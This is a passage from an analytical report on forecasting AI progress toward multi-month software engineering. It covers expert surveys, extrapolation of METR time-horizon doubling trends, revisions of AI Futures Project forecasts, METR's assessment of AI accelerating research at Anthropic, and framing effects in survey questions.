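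The pilot surveyed just eighteen people, and METR presents the results as only suggestive. On several questions, participants' answers differed by factors of hundreds or more, so replacing one or two of them could have noticeably shifted a median. Some also seem to have understood "effective compute" in different ways. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites the pilot as evidence that experts disagree about how far AI could speed up its own development. It also lists two practical obstacles to such a speedup: researchers have to work toward ambiguous goals, and it takes them a long time to learn whether a change to a training method has improved a model.

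Some specialists have quickly changed their forecasts since then. In November 2026, after METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that they all thought an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027.

### Researchers on automating their own jobs

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five came from elsewhere in industry and from nonprofits. The interviewers asked how AI would come to do AI research and which milestones would show that it was happening, but they did not collect a date from each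 person.

Seventeen of the 25 described much the same path, in which AI first becomes very good at programming, then takes over parts of research projects under human direction, and finally runs whole projects. Participants also mentioned programming more often than any other sign of progress. A professor at a Chinese university proposed testing whether a model could write 10,000 lines of code without a mistake. The professor said that ability would be enough to rewrite most of PyTorch, a software library that researchers use to build many AI models. A person would probably need several months to write and debug that much code, so this test is closer to a milestone for multi-month software engineering than anything in ESPAI 2023, but it has no date attached.

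The participants disagreed about what comes after programming. Fifteen of them distinguished carrying out research from deciding what to research, and they often expected the second to be harder for AI. Two said more specifically that the difficulty is telling good ideas from bad ones, because a model can already produce any number of ideas. A doctoral student said this might be hard to learn because most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, experts with decades of experience struggle to pick out the valuable ones, and a model trained on past work tends to reproduce what is typical. The student still expected AI to find significantly more efficient ways of training models within one or two years.

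This distinction matters for software too, since a long project includes early design decisions as well as code. A forecaster who thinks of long projects mainly as coding will give an earlier date than one who thinks of them as a series of design decisions. Other participants pointed to material limits. Computing power came up in 11 interviews and a shortage of data in five.

Field and colleagues found that researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through gradual improvements, while academics more often saw obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome. There were exceptions, including a professor who saw nothing to stop AI from doing a doctoral student's work.

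Each side had an explanation for the other's opinion. Company researchers said they had watched progress first-hand and had seen argument after argument about AI's limits turn out to be wrong. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, in which a researcher who talks about an intelligence explosion (AI improving itself faster and faster) risks looking like a crank. Skeptics replied that companies answer to investors and have reason to exaggerate. Several participants also noted that these companies attract people who already believe in rapid progress.

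All of this could be true at once, which makes it hard to decide whom to trust. Company researchers have better information, since they use models before the public does. But if mostly believers join, agreement inside a company is weak evidence that its staff are right. The study is too small to measure the divide precisely. The researchers chose participants partly through their own contacts, and used Anthropic's model Claude to sort the transcripts by opinion for their charts.

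A larger survey, *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), found a gap in the same direction between Anthropic's own staff and American workers. Over half of the staff thought that by 2030 AI could handle 80% or more of the work they do now, compared with 5% of the workers. Some of the difference must come from their jobs, because Anthropic employs many programmers and most Americans do work that AI handles less well. Experience probably contributes too. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of the staff said that it cuts the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of US adults. These answers don't amount to a forecast about long projects, because a job may consist mostly of short tasks, and AI could take over 80% of it without being able to complete a project that lasts months.

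If company researchers do expect faster progress than other experts, LEAP's date of 2030 may be a little later than they would give, though the results of its first surveys changed little when adjusted for how few of them were on the panel. Secrecy could matter more than the makeup of the panel. Of the 20 interview participants who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep models that can do AI research for their own use, and only a fifth expected them to release such models. If the first group is right, agents may be doing months of software work inside a company well before outsiders can measure them, and forecasts that depend on public measurements will seem to come true late.

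One of the company researchers assumed that METR's 50% horizon would keep doubling about every four months, and guessed that it was five doublings away from 40 hours. "If that's true, then you can put it on a calendar," the researcher said. Five doublings would take about 20 months, from late summer 2025 to spring 2027. On the same assumption, three more would bring the horizon to about two work-months by spring 2028.

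## What dates come from extending the measured trend?

The company researcher who spoke of putting 40-hour tasks "on a calendar" was extrapolating, which means extending a measured trend into the future. Extrapolation is the main alternative to asking experts for their opinions. Anyone can check the inputs and redo the calculation, but the forecaster still has to judge which part of the past to extend and how long the trend will last.

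### Counting the doublings

If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, the wait for a given task length is

$$\text{waiting time} = \text{doubling time} \times \log_2\left(\frac{\text{target horizon}}{\text{present horizon}}\right)$$

The number of doublings still to come is the base-2 logarithm of the target horizon divided by the present one, so a target eight times the present horizon is three doublings away. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. One work-month is 167 hours, which is 13.9 times as long, or 3.8 doublings. If the horizon doubled every seven months, the average from 2019 to early 2025, it would reach one work-month in about 27 months. If it doubled every four months, which fits recent models better, it would take about 15 months.

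| Target for the 50% horizon | Doublings from 12 hours | At seven months each | At four months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month (167 hours) | 3.8 | May 2028 | May 2027 |
| Two work-months (333 hours) | 4.8 | December 2028 | September 2027 |
| Three work-months (500 hours) | 5.4 | April 2029 | December 2027 |

People who extrapolate the trend expect agents to move from one-month projects to three-month ones in 6 to 11 months, because tripling the length of a project adds only 1.6 doublings. A survey respondent who pictures the extra meetings, design decisions and chances to go wrong might expect it to take longer.

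The starting point is also uncertain. Cotra gives METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. At seven months per doubling, an agent starting from 5.3 hours needs 35 months to reach one work-month, while one starting from 66 hours needs nine. The date could therefore fall anywhere between November 2026 and January 2029, even with the growth rate fixed. Most of the human times for the longest tasks are also estimates. When METR (2026) enlarged its task collection in January 2026, only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times.

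If every model's measured horizon were wrong by a factor of ten, the forecast date would move by about 23 months, because a factor of ten is 3.3 doublings at seven months each. Kwa and colleagues pointed out that even with an error this large, agents would still be completing many software tasks that take humans days or weeks within a decade. They trusted their estimate of the growth rate more than any single model's horizon, because a set of tasks that is too easy raises all the horizons together and leaves the growth rate almost unchanged.

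### METR's projection and the choice of doubling time

Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. The horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. If the line is extended, the 50% horizon passes one work-month sometime between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

As a rough check, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes in April 2025, which was 6.5 doublings short of a work-month. At 207 days per doubling, the horizon would reach a work-month in December 2028. But o3 was above the trend line, so the line itself reaches a work-month later. Kwa and colleagues called the extrapolation naive. They warned that the trend might change, and that their tasks might not represent the work of real software engineers.

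The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also extends the trend, and projects that agents will complete well-specified software tasks lasting several days by 2030 if the trend continues. This nearly agrees with METR's projection. It sounds much more cautious because it assumes a higher success rate, about 80%. Horizons at 80% success have been roughly five times shorter than those at 50%, so a 50% horizon of one work-month corresponds to an 80% horizon of about four working days.

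The bigger dispute is about which doubling time to use. For models released in 2024 alone, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 143 days, or less than five months. On SWE-bench Verified, a separate set of real software problems, they found a doubling time of about 70 days, though they suspected that the time estimates for its easier tasks were too low. By 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, an online post, was discussing tenfold growth per year, or a doubling every 3.6 months.

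A seven-month doubling time draws on six years of data but gives old models as much weight as new ones. A four-month doubling time describes the present better but relies on a few recent models, whose horizons are the hardest to measure. In the discussion of that post, one participant noticed that 50% horizons had recently risen faster than 80% horizons, although the two had previously risen together. Someone also relayed a friend's suggestion that measurement noise had inflated the latest 50% figures.

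Part of the 2024 speed-up may also come from measuring ability by task length. Fithian found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. The leading models' horizons crossed this range in 2023 and 2024, so a steady improvement in ability could have produced an unusually fast rise in measured horizons. But this can't explain why rapid growth continued after horizons reached several hours.

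### What if each doubling comes sooner than the last?

The formula assumes that every doubling takes the same time. Many forecasters expect doublings to speed up, which is called superexponential growth. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, gave two reasons. First, horizons had doubled about twice as fast from 2024 as over the whole period since 2019. Second, they had an intuition that someone who can manage a one-month project needs to learn little more to manage a two-month one, while going from one day to two may be a bigger step. If AI is similar, later doublings should require less progress than earlier ones.

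METR adds a more abstract argument in its January 2026 note on the measure's limits. An AI that was as capable as people at work of every length would have an infinite horizon, because its success rate would never fall below 50%. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so if such an AI is possible and arrives within a finite time, the horizon must at some stage grow faster than exponentially. AI could also shorten the doubling time by speeding up AI research, and forecasters have to add this separate effect to any change in the trend itself.

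Lifland and Jurkovic modeled the first kind of speed-up by making each doubling take 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes *d* months, then *n* doublings take

$$d\,(1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots + 0.9^{n-1}) = 10d\,(1 - 0.9^n)$$

This never exceeds 10*d*, however large *n* becomes. If the first doubling takes four months, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. An infinite horizon makes no literal sense for a measurement made with software tasks, but it can represent the point at which a project's length no longer makes it harder for AI. The next table starts from a 12-hour horizon and shows the wait in months if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the same time or 10% more.

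| Target horizon | 10% shorter each time | Constant | 10% longer each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month | 13 | 15 | 17 |
| Three work-months | 17 | 22 | 27 |
| One work-year | 22 | 30 | 41 |
| Ten work-years | 27 | 43 | 71 |

The assumption moves the date by less than a year in total for a project of three work-months, but by nearly four years for one of ten work-years. It therefore has a much larger effect on forecasts of the Automated Coder, which many forecasters think requires a horizon of a year or more. An AI qualifies as an Automated Coder if a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. METR warned in a January note that changing this assumption alone in the AI Futures Project's model could move the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050.

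Past data can't settle the matter. METR fitted several curves to data on models released up to March 2025, and an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, which goes to infinity at a particular date. That counts against a dramatic speed-up in those years, but a gentle one would be hard to detect with so few models. METR also saw no sign of a slowdown, but noted that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data can put the eventual ceiling almost anywhere. Lifland and Jurkovic themselves doubted that the intuition about skill carries over to AI, which had so far done well more through knowledge than through general reasoning.

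### How the AI Futures Project's dates moved

The AI Futures Project publishes its assumptions and revises them often, so readers can see which ones affect its dates. Its best-known work is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress published in April 2025. Over the next twenty months, the forecasts behind it used three different milestones. The table gives the median dates from two of the project's forecasters, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo.

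| Forecast made | Milestone | Lifland | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2030 | – |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | early 2032 | late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2030 | mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | January 2030 | November 2027 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

Besides being skilled, a superhuman coder had to finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer. The company also had to be able to run 30 times as many of these agents as it had research engineers, using 5% of its computing power. Lifland and Jurkovic began with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland gave a 45% chance that doublings would get shorter, and Jurkovic gave 40%.

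Lifland and Jurkovic disagreed much more about the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Lifland's median was ten years, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years, and Jurkovic's was a month and a half. At a constant 4.5 months per doubling, reaching Lifland's median would take 28 months longer than reaching Jurkovic's. Yet both got a median of 2027 from this model, partly because doubling times shrink as the horizon grows, so the last doublings happen quickly.

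Their other method produced something closer to a forecast of month-long software engineering. A fitted curve projected that AI would far outperform most people on RE-Bench, the set of day-long AI research tasks, in 2026. The method started from that date and added time for each ability AI would still lack. The first was completing, with 80% reliability, software projects that take a person about a month and come with clear instructions and tests. Lifland allowed 18 months for this, Jurkovic 16, and two professional forecasters from the firm FutureSearch about 13. These estimates point to 2027 or the first half of 2028.

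The forecasters disagreed more about the next steps. Jurkovic expected it to take another three months before agents could work without the tests, from only a vague description of the goal. Lifland expected six months and the FutureSearch pair 18. Much of a real project is finding out what the customer wants and noticing when something is wrong, so FutureSearch's later date may be the better guide to projects like the billing replacement.

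Both models soon needed corrections. In May 2025, after feedback, Lifland's version of the horizon model moved from 2027 to 2029, and the other model moved from 2028 to 2030. In December, the team disclosed a programming error that had exaggerated how much AI would speed up research along the way, making one model's date about nine months too early. Lifland's personal forecast had been 2030 from the start because Lifland expected the models to contain mistakes. This is a good reason to adjust a model's output before adopting it, though it doesn't show how large the adjustment should be.

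*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) describes the April 2026 revision. By then the team had switched to the somewhat easier Automated Coder milestone, adopted METR's newer measurements and added three recent models. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% horizon needed for an Automated Coder from three years to one, citing how impressive Claude Opus 4.6 was.

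Cutting the target horizon to a third removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at Kokotajlo's new rate. The faster rate made a bigger difference because it shortens each of the ten or so remaining doublings by a month and a half. It was based on uncertain measurements, whereas the shorter target was based on an impression of one model, and nobody had observed what horizon an Automated Coder needs. On Kokotajlo's new figures, an 80% horizon of three work-months would come two doublings before the one-year horizon. That is at most eight months before mid-2028, so late 2027 at the earliest.

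### From task length to coding speed

By August 2026, the team itself was calling the horizon method's weaknesses "huge". Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they did not know what horizon corresponded to an Automated Coder, or even whether any finite horizon did. They gave most weight to a new measure, coding speed-up, which is how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work with AI's help. A speed-up of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they assumed that the amount above 1 doubles at a steady rate.

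Kokotajlo estimated a speed-up of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months and a speed-up of 20 once an Automated Coder existed. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19:

$$5 \times \log_2\left(\frac{20-1}{2-1}\right) \approx 21 \text{ months}$$

This gives May 2028. The target speed-up is easier to estimate than a required horizon, but the current speed-up is much harder to measure. A METR experiment found speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. But Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of 4 in April 2026. With Kokotajlo's other numbers unchanged, starting from 1.04 gives spring 2030, and starting from 4 gives autumn 2027.

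The growth rate has the same problem. Kokotajlo's five months was a cautious reading of Anthropic surveys in which the speed-up rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. At face value, these figures imply a doubling every two months. But the earlier figure is a median from staff chosen for their heavy use of Anthropic's coding agent, and the later one is a geometric mean from another survey, so the two are not strictly comparable. METR (2026) had already criticized an Anthropic report's use of a staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and added that people struggle to judge how much AI helps them.

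A third method extended the trend in AI companies' revenue, assuming that more capable models earn more money. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date, and became slightly more confident. But Kokotajlo chose the inputs for all three, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The team acknowledged that it might have unconsciously picked values that supported its existing views, and that Lifland had seen results from the simple speed-up model before choosing some values.

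The final August forecasts remained far apart. Kokotajlo gave an 80% range from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland gave one from June 2027 to October 2070. Brendan Halstead, whose median was January 2029, suspected that AI's judgment and trustworthiness might improve more slowly than its technical skill and come to limit the speed-up. All three forecasts are conditional on companies going as fast as is technically possible, with no government intervention.

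### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Three months later, METR's November 2026 assessment of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic made even the team's fastest forecast look too slow, and the team had to explain why. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees.

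The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been gaining points 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the ratio was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

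The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than its pace. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably contributed more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year. Publishing the redacted evidence behind the 80% figure might not settle the question, since METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

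In their November update, Lifland and colleagues took the assessment to mean that AI had made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. In August, the chance of such a large effect by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model. The assessment was the biggest reason the team now expected to see its Superhuman AI Researcher milestone, when AI replaces human researchers, in 2027. Several simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. When the team kept only the model's simulated futures that matched the 1.7 figure, the median was February 2027. The median was later when the futures also had to match a smaller effect in May.

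Both the evidence and the milestone changed in this apparent jump of years. The earlier dates were for coding, and the new one is for research, which is harder. An AI that could replace researchers could presumably write their code, so the update implies an Automated Coder in 2027 or sooner. The team had not worked out why its model had failed, and called its explanations highly preliminary. Selecting the simulations that match a surprising observation is reasonable only if the model can represent whatever caused that observation.

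Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued that doubling overall progress would require a much larger effect on researchers. Suppose better methods and growing computing power each normally contribute half of progress. If computing power grows as before, methods must improve three times as fast for the total to double. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, and computing power is no larger than before, tripling the rate of discovery takes nine times as much work. Cotra allowed a range of four to nine, then raised the estimate to about ten because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

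Anthropic staff had informally reported a speed-up of about 12, which Cotra considered a surprisingly close match. But METR had found this kind of evidence unreliable, and Cotra had not seen the unredacted assessment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, largely accepted METR's conclusions but acknowledged that the estimates could be wrong or progress could hit a bottleneck.

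If time horizons were growing as fast as Anthropic's index, their doubling time would fall from 143 days in 2024 to about 72 days, and AI agents would reach a 50% horizon of three work-months in March 2027, 13 months after Opus 4.6. This date is much less secure than METR's finding because the index measures performance on well-specified tasks at one company.

Naam objects that such extrapolations fail on real work. Naam estimated a 33-fold gap, or about five doublings, between horizons on METR's scale and those inside OpenAI. A constant gap of that size would put office work 20 months behind the benchmark if horizons double every four months, and almost three years behind if they double every seven. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. Kwa and colleagues, by contrast, found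 that agents did worse on messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate. However, those tasks were short and automatically scored, while Naam's comparison covers only four months and relies on inferred horizons. Neither is good evidence of how fast agents improve on projects that last months.

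## How much does the form of the answer change the forecast?

Whether a survey asks for a year, a probability or something else can affect a forecast as much as the choice of doubling time does when someone extends a trend. The form ought to make no difference. Someone who says a milestone has a 50% chance of arriving by a date 40 years away should also answer "50%" when asked how likely it is within 40 years. When questions with the same or nearly the same content get different answers, researchers call the difference a framing effect. No published experiment seems to have tested for one in forecasts of multi-month software engineering, so the evidence comes from other AI milestones and, in the most extreme case, from a question about human extinction.

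### A year or a probability?

In ESPAI's 2023 round, respondents were randomly assigned to give either years (fixed-probabilities questions) or probabilities (fixed-years questions), so a large gap between the two groups' forecasts almost certainly comes from the form of the question.

Grace and colleagues found that two forms of the same question gave dates 17 years apart for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The 875 respondents who answered the fixed-probabilities question gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2040, while the 837 who answered the fixed-years question gave it the same chance by 2057. The headline date of 2047 combines the two groups. Fixed-years questions also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

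The combined forecast date moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, after a year of surprising AI progress, so the form of the answer changed the date more than that progress did. The format doesn't explain the shift between the surveys, because both rounds used both forms, and even the later of the two 2023 answers was closer than the combined 2022 forecast (34 years away, compared with 37). But someone who compares one survey's fixed-years answers with another's fixed-probabilities answers could easily mistake the effect of the format for a change of opinion.

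The 2023 dates come from fitted and averaged curves, which might contribute to the gap. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives plain medians, which allow a cleaner check. If half of a group expects the chance to reach 50% within 40 years, then half must give at least 50% when asked about 40 years, so the median probability should be 50%. Every entry in the last column of this table would then be 50%.

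| Milestone for AI | Median wait for a 50% chance | Other group's median probability for that many years |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 40 years | 30% |
| Doing an AI researcher's job | 50 years | 10% |
| Proving publishable theorems | 50 years | 40% |
| Composing a Top 40 song | 10 years | 27.5% |
| Driving trucks for a living | 10 years | 50% |
| Writing simple Python programs | 10 years | 50% |
| Faking a new Taylor Swift song | 10 years | 60% |

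The Python task is the closest of these to software engineering, though it only involved short programs such as one that sorts a list. The two groups agreed exactly on its 50% date. Near-term tasks in general show a weaker effect than HLMI does. The fixed-probabilities group gave 15 tasks a median wait of exactly ten years, and for those tasks the other group's ten-year probability was below 50% in seven cases, exactly 50% in five and above it in three. Levermore (2023), who scored some of the survey's forecasts, had already disputed that fixed-years answers are consistently later. In a sample of ten tasks, Levermore counted five with later answers, three with equal ones and two with earlier ones. (One of the five, transcribing speech, belongs with the earlier ones, since its ten-year probability was 65%.)

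The gap between the two forms is much larger for forecasts of when a task becomes nearly certain. For 14 tasks, the fixed-probabilities group's median date for a 90% chance was exactly 10 or 20 years away. The fixed-years group gave less than 90% for 13 of them, and often far less. For example, the fixed-probabilities group gave AI a 90% chance of matching human telephone bankers within ten years, while the fixed-years group gave it a 40% chance. Even for the Python task, the answers at 20 years were 90% and 79%. AI Impacts' *Chance date bias* describes the fixed-years forecasts as a little flatter, and reports the same tendency among people outside AI research, who were workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay.

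Nobody has established why the two forms of question produce different forecasts. One possibility is that a fixed-probabilities question makes people name a year for 90% even if they doubt that the chance will ever get that high, while a fixed-years question lets them express that doubt with a low probability. Respondents may also take the years in the question as a hint, so that "10, 20 and 50 years" seem like the sensible dates to consider. If so, a question about software agents that named 2027, 2028 and 2030 might lead to earlier forecasts instead of later ones.

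No one has shown which form is more accurate. Levermore tested only the fixed-probabilities answers, in early 2023, and found that they would have scored worse if every date had been 1.2 or 1.5 times further away. Fixed-years forecasts are later but also flatter, so moving every date by a constant factor doesn't test them. Levermore left them out because none of the years in those questions had arrived. The first of those years, ten years after the 2016 survey, arrived in mid-2026. The ten-year probabilities from the two forms can now be compared directly, but no such comparison seems to have appeared.

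For eight-hour software tasks, LEAP's panelists gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance, which is the form of answer that produced earlier dates in ESPAI. If they had instead given a probability for 2030, the experts' median might have been below 50%, though the Python result suggests that the difference could be small. ESPAI's results also count against the idea that having to name a year made LEAP's experts too cautious about these tasks, because the people who named years in ESPAI were less cautious. The comparison is loose, since the LEAP answer that looked bolder was a task length, which ESPAI never asked for.

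### A probability or a share of the vote?

LEAP's first survey, in summer 2025, had a question whose answers are easy to mistake for probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid progress. It asked panelists what percentage of the panel would, at that time, choose each one as the best match for what had happened. Under slow progress, AI can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person around eight hours, while under rapid progress it outcompetes any human software engineer.

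On average, the experts expected 28% of the panel to choose slow progress and 23% to choose rapid progress, leaving about half for moderate. Murphy and colleagues originally reported the 23% as the chance of rapid progress. Yarrow Bouchard objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) that the experts had predicted a share of votes, which isn't enough on its own to work out a probability. For instance, a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

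Bouchard's other example was the question of what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a volcano in Iceland has erupted between now and then. An eruption is hard to miss, so the answer will be close to 0% or 100%. Two people who put the chance of an eruption at 51% and 49% barely disagree about the volcano, but the first can reasonably predict 100% and the second 0%.

Whether 100% is the *best* answer for the first person depends on how the organizers score answers. The next table compares answering 100% with answering 51% for a forecaster who thinks an eruption is 51% likely.

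| Answer | Error if it erupts | Error if it doesn't | Expected error | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 100 | 49 | 4,900 |
| 51% | 49 | 51 | 50 | 2,499 |

An answer of 100% is slightly better if the penalty is the size of the error, but 51% is much better if the penalty is the square of the error, which punishes big misses heavily. The pseudonymous writer titotal reported in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts* (2025) that LEAP scores this question by squared error. For an event that nobody could dispute, a panelist who wanted the prize should therefore have answered with their own probability. The Institute's original reading would have been correct in that case, provided that panelists thought about scoring while answering the question, which was three and a half pages long.

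AI progress is much easier to dispute than an eruption. Some panelists will probably choose "rapid" in 2030 even if most think it is wrong, and others will refuse to choose it even if most think it is right. Let *p* be a forecaster's probability of rapid progress, *a* the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" if it happened, and *b* the share that would choose it if it didn't. The best answer under squared error is the expected share:

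$$s = p\,a + (1-p)\,b$$

If *p* is 23%, *a* is 90% and *b* is 20%, the expected share is 36%, well above the forecaster's real probability. The formula can also be used to work back from an answer to a probability. If a forecaster answers 23% and expects *a* to be 90% and *b* to be 10%, their probability of rapid progress is 16%. If they expect *b* to be 20% instead, it is only 4%. The reported average of 23% is therefore consistent with a wide range of beliefs about AI, and the survey has no information to narrow that range.

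Panelists may also have understood the question in different ways. The survey asked for a share, but the Institute's report described the result in its main text as the probability of rapid progress, and in a footnote as the probability that panelists would choose rapid progress. As titotal argued, panelists could have confused these quantities too, since the researchers had. David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part, admitted misreading the question. Nobody knows how many others did, so correcting the report's wording can't fully fix the data.

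The Institute's staff defended the design on the grounds that opinions may differ in 2030 about which scenario came true, and a vote gives the researchers something definite to score. Ezra Karger of the Institute added that some experts will say "rapid" whatever happens, and that asking them to predict their colleagues' votes separates the panel's view from their own fixed opinions. In titotal's view, one question can't do this, because a person who says "50%" might think rapid progress is an even bet and trust the panel to recognize it, or might think the panel will vote at random. Instead, titotal proposed asking directly for the chance of each scenario and adding separate questions about the panel that can be scored.

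By early December 2025, the Institute had corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Karger argued that the error had little effect on the report's five main findings, each of which rests on several pieces of evidence. That seems fair, and titotal didn't claim otherwise. But the mistaken figure was one of the few in the report about AI progress as a whole, and readers were likely to quote it on its own.

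LEAP has since used a better form. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists. The median expert said 80%. This answer still depends on how far people trust the panel, but it is the probability of a definite event with a clear resolution rule. A question about software engineering tasks that take months could use the same form if no benchmark can measure such long tasks by the time the question resolves.

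### Was the slowest scenario already ambitious?

The correction doesn't address Bouchard's first complaint, that the three scenarios had no option for little or no progress. Bouchard thought even the slow scenario described something close to artificial general intelligence. In it, AI would do day-long programming jobs and write literature reviews at the level of a capable doctoral student, and robots would load and unload dishwashers in some homes. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the median date for a reliable household robot was mid-2032. Bouchard feared anchoring, where people stay close to a figure or description they have just seen. If the lowest option is high, panelists may treat it as the least that could happen.

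Connacher Murphy, one of the report's authors, replied under Bouchard's post in a personal capacity that panelists had to choose the best match, so anyone who expected even less progress could still choose "slow". Murphy added that some people had made the opposite complaint, that the slow scenario had already come true in 2025. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to the Institute, pointed out that the experts gave the slow scenario only 28%. If they had thought it wildly ambitious, they would presumably have given it far more.

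Bouchard answered, correctly, that anchoring would also produce a low figure for the slow scenario, and that nobody can detect a framing effect by looking at one version of a question. ESPAI's researchers assigned their two forms at random, which is how they know that the forms give different dates. To settle the dispute over LEAP, the Institute would have to show half the panel a fourth scenario in which AI stalls, and compare the answers. Tereick agreed that such an option might have improved the question. Murphy said that LEAP was testing for framing effects and would publish more about them.

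The slow scenario now looks like a modest expectation for the end of 2030, at least for programming. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated 50% horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, less than a year after the survey. This doesn't prove that AI had already met the scenario's programming condition, because METR's tasks are tidier than freelance jobs and the scenario required AI to be about as reliable as a professional. Household robots may turn out differently. Panelists had to choose the scenario that fitted best overall, and none combined fast progress in software with slow progress in robotics. The answers therefore can't be turned into a forecast about software, whichever side is right about anchoring.

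### Percentages or odds?

The largest framing effect in this debate is from an experiment published in 2023 by Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute. They asked college-educated members of the public how likely humanity was to go extinct by 2100. When people answered with a percentage, the median was 5%, or 1 in 20. When they saw examples of unlikely events, such as being struck by lightning, and completed the phrase "1 in X", the median was 1 in 15 million. The first estimate is 750,000 times as large as the second.

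The second version used a new format and included examples, so we can't tell from the medians alone which change mattered more. Grace and colleagues stress the examples, and note that AI researchers might be less easily swayed because they know the subject and are used to numbers. Murphy regards the result mainly as a problem of measuring very small probabilities, separate from the wider issue of how to phrase a question.

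Small probabilities are probably a special case, because people who answer in percentages mostly use whole numbers, and the smallest above zero is 1%. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely has almost no way to distinguish one chance in a thousand from one in ten million, and may write 1% or 5% to mean "unlikely, but possible". The odds format can express all these values, and the examples show people how to use it. Near 50%, whole percentages are precise enough, and most people have a good sense of an even chance from tossing coins, whether it is written as "1 in 2" or "50%".

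The factor of 750,000 is also a poor guide to how much dates would move, because that depends on the change in percentage points. The answer fell by only five points, from 5% to almost zero. LEAP's median expert forecast, which assumes that artificial general intelligence arrives this century, gives a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050. The probability rises by a little over two points a year, so a five-point change would move the median date by about two years. No experiment has shown that switching to odds would move answers near 50% by even that much.

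The effect could matter more for forecasts of software progress that many people consider very unlikely, such as an agent completing a three-month project within a few weeks of the survey. Comparing an outcome with rare events can lead to a very low forecast. Bouchard, for example, judged that a version of the rapid scenario in which such AI is also in wide use by the end of 2030 would be more surprising than being struck by lightning in the same period, and so put its chance below 1 in 250,000.

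## How much does the description of the milestone change the forecast?

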